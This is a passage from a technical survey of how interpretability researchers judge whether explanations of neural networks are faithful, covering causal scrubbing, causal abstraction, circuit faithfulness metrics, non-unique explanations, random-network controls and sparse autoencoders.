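L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are randomly matched with the wrong examples. If the original loss is 1, the random loss is 5 and the scrubbed loss is 2, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the difference between the random and original losses.

Redwood Research preferred resampling because researchers are usually testing the claim that a component carries no relevant information about the particular input. Even if that claim is true, the network may depend on the component having a typical value. Zero is often not typical, and the component may never take its average value.

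A commenter objected that a scrubbed network can have the same loss as the original while computing a different function. Suppose a network has learned sin(x), but the researchers measure its loss on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed network that produced cos(x) would have the same average squared error over a full cycle, so the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss even though the two functions disagree almost everywhere. The commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs instead.

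The developers replied that researchers can choose a measure suited to the behaviour they want to explain, and that comparing outputs would not solve the underlying problem. If two components each contribute sin(x) and a third contributes −sin(x), an explanation that includes only one of the first two matches the output perfectly but omits the other two components. Matching outputs is indeed not enough, but the objection still applies to a high loss-recovered score presented on its own.

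Causal scrubbing also lets vague hypotheses pass. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss. The score is therefore informative only when the hypothesis is specific enough to permit many replacements.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Its main test is the interchange intervention. The researcher patches an activation in the network, makes the corresponding change to a variable in the algorithm, and checks whether their outputs match.

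For example, a network might add three numbers, and a researcher might propose that it first computes the sum of the first two. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. In the proposed algorithm, replacing the partial sum 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network stores that partial sum at the proposed location, patching in the location's value from the source run should also give 12. But if the location stores the sum of the last two numbers, the network will output 1 + 12 = 13. Both versions add correctly on every ordinary input, so checking outputs without patching could not reveal the mistake.

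Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such interventions on which the algorithm and the network agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, write that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation under the set of interventions performed. The measure is one way to grade faithfulness by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg urged, and it avoids their model assumption because it can distinguish two networks with identical outputs. The result still depends on which inputs and locations the researcher tests. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss structure in the network.

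### When the ablation changes the score

Researchers who test a circuit have many small decisions to make. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, grouped them under six headings:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- which replacement values to use
- at which token positions to ablate
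- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit, whose original score was 87%. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections only at the token positions in the original description, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages also lowered them, although for connections the difference was not statistically significant.

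Faithfulness scores even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing the circuit's result by the model's gives 100%, but dividing first and then averaging gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and dividing first gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

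Averages also hid large variation between prompts. Faithfulness scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that is too strong on some prompts and too weak on others can look faithful on average without explaining the model's behaviour on many of them.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer to show that the choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. The researchers knew exactly how the model worked because an engineer had written its program and compiled it into weights. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling from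 another text of the same length, which leaves it unchanged.

An earlier study had tested search methods based on resampling against a circuit defined by zero ablation, and the methods failed to recover it fully. Miller and colleagues tested three methods against a circuit defined by the same kind of ablation the methods used. All three recovered it perfectly, though two had been modified.

They concluded that the ablation partly determines the task. With zero ablation, the indirect-object circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. With mean ablation, it only has to choose between the names. Both tasks are reasonable to study in GPT-2, so different results for them don't contradict each other. But a faithfulness score means little if researchers don't say which task they tested, and the large differences between prompts are a problem whichever task they choose.

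### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three pass-or-fail tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining model be statistically unrelated to that of the full model. Minimality requires that removing any connection from the circuit change performance more than removing one from a random path that the researchers add to it.

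| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small, and the others come from much smaller transformers. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data showed no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a violation.

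Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. They also contained unnecessary parts, since removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

Oddly, when Shi and colleagues patched in activations from similar sentences, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

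### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Networks often seem to store a concept across many units instead of in one. If we treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, the concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction v so that patching along it changes the output as intended:

patched activation = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

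Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed through a route the network does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input x. Its three internal units have values x, 0 and x, and its output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output, the second could affect the output but is always 0, and only the third carries the signal.

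Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Yet the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The patch used variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

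They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small by training directions to represent which of the two names came first. One direction was in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and the other was in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect later calculations.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
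| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from a part that should have had no effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part was removed, and Makelov and colleagues considered it faithful. They did not reject patching along directions, but they wanted further evidence that the network uses a patched direction in normal operation.

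Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agreed was the right answer. Without the unit's disconnected part, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the good explanation would count as an illusion too. They got 1.8 because they left the rest of the direction shorter than unit length. If it is rescaled to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues did, the patch gives 5, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction. Either way, the check cannot identify the good direction in this network.

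Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, in a model that gets more than 90% right. They read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such contributions together could change the answer. Wu and colleagues replied that the measure can be large even when the output probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half.

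The two groups agree on the toy network's arithmetic but not on what an explanation should describe. Wu and colleagues hold that a successful patch reveals real causal structure, even if the network seldom uses it. Makelov and colleagues wanted an explanation to identify what produced the output in an ordinary run. If faithfulness means accuracy about what produced the output, their requirement is the right one, although their check for it is imperfect.

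Wu and colleagues' own experiments also complicate the picture of the circuit. They looked for the name-position signal in each attention head of the layer where it mainly emerges, including two heads to which Wang and colleagues had assigned it. No single head gave an accuracy above 0%, and the signal appeared only when they considered many heads together.

### Benchmarks with known or agreed answers

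Researchers have no correct answer against which to check a circuit found in GPT-2, so they also test search methods on networks built to have known circuits. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers of this kind. ACDC, a method that ablates connections one at a time, was much better at finding their circuits than methods that learn which parts to mask, and was statistically indistinguishable from a faster method based on integrated gradients. Each network performs only one algorithm, so a method that succeeds on them may not work on a language model. Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot find a circuit in such a simple network is unlikely to be faithful on a larger one.

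*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) proposed common tests for ordinary language models, covering four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and another compares methods for locating a variable, such as the position of a name. Distributed alignment search was best at locating variables, while the units of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.

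The benchmark combines faithfulness scores across many circuit sizes to avoid favouring one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. A common procedure makes such comparisons possible, but Miller and colleagues' argument implies that it also determines which question researchers answer when they find a circuit.

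Published accounts of circuits create a further difficulty now that researchers use language models to do interpretability work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the main classes of attention head in the indirect-object circuit and refers to published work and tutorials, though it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. A system that can recall a circuit like this could pass a rediscovery test without examining the network.

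### Testing what a head carries

Researchers often assign an attention head a role, such as "selects addition", after finding that removing it hurts the model's performance and that its activation contains relevant information. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether such a head carries an operation that would also work in another prompt. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and date and time calculations.

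The clearest case was a set of five heads in the model Qwen. Removing them made the correct answer to time calculations about 6.5 times less likely and did much less damage to other tasks. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

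Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a prompt that used the same operation as the target. The patch had carried over something general about the context, and the first increase was not evidence that it had carried addition. None of the heads tested this way transferred an operation cleanly.

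The method can sometimes detect a transferable state. Adding a known task direction to a prompt that did not specify a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is closer to the situation in the head experiments. Quirke therefore left open the possibility that these models contain transferable operations, which could lie in MLPs or be spread over groups of heads. The full set of controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations.

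## When several explanations pass the same test

Wang and colleagues required circuit completeness because a model might contain two identical circuits. Both would pass a test that checks only whether a circuit reproduces the output. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence a test allows can distinguish it from its rivals. The term comes from statistics, where parameters are identifiable if different values always predict different data. When two explanations predict the same data, collecting more of it will not help to choose between them.

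### One signal, two copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two units, A and B. Its output Y is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one unit is 1. Y therefore always equals X.

The four possible circuits contain neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0. The table gives the output of the network and of each circuit, first on ordinary inputs and then when the researcher also forces one unit to 1.

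| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B}, the only one that includes both pathways, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two units alike can break the tie.

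Intervening on single units distinguishes the explanations. When the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but {B} predicts 0 because it leaves out A. {A} fails in the same way when the researcher forces B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every case. Forcing A to 1 is an interchange intervention because A has that value on the other input.

The example can also show why a single circuit may have several interpretations. A and B agree on every ordinary input, so someone who only watches the network can't tell whether the output unit computes "A or B", computes "A and B", or just copies one of them. Forcing A and B to disagree would show which it does.

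If at least one candidate explanation answers every query exactly, adding interventions can reduce the number that pass but never increase it. But the right interventions were obvious in this example because everyone knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

### Listing every explanation

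Méloux and colleagues had earlier looked for the same problem in networks that had learned Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation.

Some researchers first locate a computation in the network and then work out what it is, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect-object circuit. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for places that could carry it out, as in causal abstraction. When both approaches were tested, neither gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network under intervention, and an algorithm could fit it in more than one place. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*,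 many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both faithful and minimal.

These were toy networks, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about ordinary language models. One prompt was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

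Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the correct answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was larger. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but it makes sense that many different subsets can change an answer when the model is already close to changing it. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from counting only whether the answer changed.

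### Matching any algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues wanted researchers to avoid "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's workings, and offered causal abstraction as a common language for the field. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that causal abstraction cannot rule out such stories unless researchers also make assumptions about how networks store information.

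Their proof concerns the alignment map, a reversible function that distributed alignment search uses to re-encode a layer's activations. The method patches some of the re-encoded values, then converts the result back into activations. Researchers normally use a linear map that rotates or reflects the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

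Sutter and colleagues showed that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
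- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result is less surprising because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, since every input leaves distinct activations. The map can identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would do after an intervention, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. A network that worked like one of the two sorting programs could therefore be matched just as well to the other.

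Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. They therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses its answer accordingly. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

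The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored almost perfectly before and after that point, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, an algorithm that simply stored the first input stayed at about 50% with every map, including the non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues think a larger map would have succeeded.

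Restricting the map to linear functions makes the score meaningful again. This is reasonable if networks store each variable along directions in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. But there is evidence that networks store some variables in other ways, which a linear map could miss. More complex maps could find these variables, but a high score would then prove little. Sutter and colleagues called this a dilemma and found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

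Testing on unfamiliar data is a partial remedy. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A map that captured how the model tracks the order of names should work whichever names are used. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes restricting the candidate algorithms to those based on established linguistic rules. This would leave fewer algorithms to test, but an unrestricted map could still match any of them to a network that doesn't use it.

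### The dead salmon and the random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested a very large number of places without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

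*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, and calls it a "dead salmon" when a method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. For example, Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps persist after randomization. Researchers have also found apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder units in random networks.

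The proposed control is to run the same method on networks with the same architecture but random weights. If B random networks give B scores, the p-value for the trained network's score is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The control takes fairly little compute because it doesn't require retraining any network.

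Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomized versions of it. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the randomized versions.

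A random network can do well on such a test because information about the words survives a pass through random layers. A probe's success on BERT's other layers is therefore not evidence that training created the information about parts of speech, though those layers may still contain it. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than probes on random ones, even though the input representations already contained much of the geographic information.

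The paper calls this control a low bar. In the example with two copies of X, {A} and {B} would probably both beat explanations of random networks, and researchers would still have no way to choose between them. Comparing the chosen components with random components has limits too. Yavuz found that removing 12 neurons from a small model cut its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed and showed no sign of carrying information about the particular city.

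### Too little evidence or too many causes

Non-uniqueness has two sources, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a different remedy for each. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. For instance, many probes may fit the same activations equally well but disagree on new data. Underspecification mainly affects probes, feature attributions and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer or simpler explanations.

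Overdetermination means that the network actually contains several mechanisms, each enough to produce the output, as with the loan applicant's refusal. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. Allowing only simple explanations can make the problem worse, as when the preference for small circuits ruled out {A, B}. Researchers need more varied interventions instead.

### Is there one explanation to find?

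Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that a network contains a real explanation of its behaviour. They call it the ur-explanation, an idealized account of how the network's learned structures turn inputs into outputs. In their terms, an explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Two sorting programs can be behaviourally faithful to each other without either being explanatorily faithful to the other.

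To argue that ur-explanations exist and are unique, they adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, networks that make accurate predictions on new data must have captured some real structure. If a researcher's account of a network accurately predicts its activations at every layer, it would likewise be a remarkable coincidence if the account were wrong.

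The argument gives some reason to believe that a successful explanation is approximately true, but less reason to believe that it is the only correct one. Several explanations may be equally successful, and then their success cannot show which is right. Explanatory faithfulness does help in the example with two copies, because {A} does not describe the activation of B. It helps less if researchers are allowed to use any map from activations to an algorithm's steps.

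*The Dead Salmons* takes a pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a simplified model of the network that exists to answer certain questions. The researcher declares which questions matter, which explanations are admissible and how to measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where q ranges over the chosen questions and D measures the difference between two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme, because it equals 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as 1. There is no single correct explanation for every purpose, but once the researcher has made these choices, which explanation has the lowest error is an objective matter. If several tie, the researcher should report them all.

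The two positions are closer than they first appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its users already understand, what they want to do, and how much precision they need. Someone who wants to steer a model can use a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. *The Dead Salmons* doesn't deny that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but argues that anyone who wants to recover that algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. This seems right, so identifiability matters more to those who believe in one true explanation than to those who don't.

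### Different circuits, same mechanism

Another reply to the non-uniqueness results is that circuits can differ in ways that don't matter. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data.

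Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most word groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They concluded that search methods draw from a family of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they used small transformers trained to follow two rules with different components.

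Whether interchangeable circuits count as one explanation depends on what the explanation is for. In the example with two copies, {A} and {B} do the same thing, so either one explains how the network gets its answer. But someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about both, because removing one leaves the other working.

Other results suggest that circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not function alike. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that a circuit can change substantially when researchers swap in equivalent examples of the same concept, and offers a method that guarantees stability. A stable circuit is easier to reproduce, but it could still be one of several valid explanations. Researchers also cannot simply insist on the smallest circuit. *Tracking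 Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does not require minimal circuits because finding them is computationally intractable. Without that requirement, adding a variable that has no effect on the output produces another faithful circuit.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, take a more constructive approach and ask which claims about a mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. They measure how much information each experiment gives, on average, for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network for which the claim is false. If this quantity, D\*, is zero, no number of experiments will help. Otherwise, a procedure certain to confirm the claim in the end, with a probability of at most α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

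log(1/α) / D\*

experiments. For α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, that is about 300. If two networks always give the same outputs, D\* is zero for any experiment that looks only at inputs and outputs. Recording or changing what happens inside can make it positive.

They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Many such claims don't require a unique explanation. For example, "some set of at most three heads carries the answer" can be true even if several sets do. But uniqueness can sometimes be tested too. He and colleagues checked every pair of attention heads in five models that shared GPT-2 small's architecture and differed only in random seed. In each model, exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer to the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small itself, the smallest sufficient set had three heads.

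## Judging an explanation by how well it reconstructs the model

A claim such as "at most three heads carry the answer" covers only a small part of a network. A more demanding standard requires that someone with only the explanation could rebuild the network's activations or outputs. It is popular because it produces a numerical score, needs no human labels and can be applied to thousands of units at once. Meeting it does not establish that an explanation is true.

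### Predicting a neuron from its description

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 MLP neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit whose activation on each token is one number. They scored each description in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
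2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some other passages, and estimates the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the estimated and actual activations.

This is forward simulation, with a neuron in place of the whole model and GPT-4 in place of a person. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, but these were rare. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, later wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable even by the project's most generous measure.

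A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. Suppose a neuron responds only to "Paris" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to capital cities. If Paris is the only capital in the test passages, the estimates will be perfect, even though a passage mentioning Rome would reveal the mistake.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions more strictly. They first checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its description. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether it affects how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts described.

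The second failure can happen because a description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron does to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John.

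### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

Researchers had another reason to doubt that neurons were the right thing to describe, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across many neurons, and that these directions overlap.

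Sparse autoencoders try to recover those directions. In a standard version, an activation vector x passes through a layer of units f, usually many more than x has entries, and comes out as a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active unit, so most units stay at zero on any one input. Each unit adds a fixed direction, a column of V, to the reconstruction. Designers hold the length of these columns fixed because training could otherwise reduce this penalty by shrinking f and enlarging V. Researchers then interpret a unit by looking at the texts that activate it.

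The penalty on active units distorts the reconstruction even in simple cases. If x has length a along the direction of a single unit, the loss at activation f is (a − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the reconstruction is always a little too weak.

The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a network uses one coordinate for "red" and another for "triangle", so that a red triangle gives (1, 1). Two units, one for each coordinate, reconstruct this with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" unit along the diagonal reconstructs it just as well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If most red things in the data are triangles, training may produce the combined unit even though the network stores colour and shape separately, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

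### Loss recovered and what it hides

A small error in x̂ could still matter a great deal to the model, so researchers also insert x̂ in place of x and measure how well the model predicts the next token. They often report

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model) × 100%

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero is its loss after zero ablation of x. Causal scrubbing uses a similar formula, but with randomly matched outputs as the baseline.

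Zero ablation damages most models so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the loss rises from 1.5 to 2.0 with the autoencoder and to 11.5 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss. But Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute to achieve. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits would require inserting several autoencoders at once, which could degrade performance further.

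In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that the zero-ablation baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. He proposed also judging autoencoders by whether people can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a unit to activate. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought Bushnaq's point was right but that the conversion into computation was hard to do well.

### Random networks and practical tasks

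In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual scores depend on anything a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on versions of those models with random weights. An automated pipeline used a language model to describe the autoencoders' units, then tested the descriptions. Its scores were similar for the trained and random models, and measures of reconstruction quality were broadly similar too.

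As with the probes on randomized versions of BERT, units that respond to particular words can appear without any training, so these scores need the comparison with random networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* later recommended. The units found in trained models may still be meaningful, since they may represent more abstract concepts, which would not raise these scores.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported another kind of failure in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Simple linear probes on the model's activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used a few sparse autoencoder units did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made sparse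 autoencoders a lower priority.

Failure at a practical task does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful, because a true description of a model might be useless for catching harmful requests. The team's finding that linear probes also did worse on the reconstruction x̂ than on the original x is more relevant to faithfulness, because it means the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent that was present in the model.

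### Replacing part of the model

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one place in a model but does not show how the model computes them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tried to reconstruct the computation using a network called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units reads the input to the MLP at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few units are active at a time.

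Substituting the transcoder for every MLP produces a replacement model made of units that people can try to interpret. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

A model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to any single answer, so the researchers built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. It keeps the attention patterns from the original run and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off. These corrections force its output to match the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The researchers draw this model as an attribution graph, with arrows showing how much each unit contributes to later units and to the answer. The error terms appear in the graph as sources, but the graph doesn't explain where they come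 from. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to the words it did.

Ameisen and colleagues used the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the replacement model reaches its outputs by the same mechanism as the original, and acknowledged that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee it. For example, an MLP might add two digits by combining a representation of each. A transcoder could reproduce its output perfectly with a hundred units, one for each pair of digits, but the graph would then describe a lookup table instead of the MLP's method. Changing the representation of one digit inside the original model would show the difference.

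The researchers therefore changed units' values and compared the effects in the original and replacement models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over several layers, so a single arrow between neighbouring layers is better supported than a long chain of arrows.

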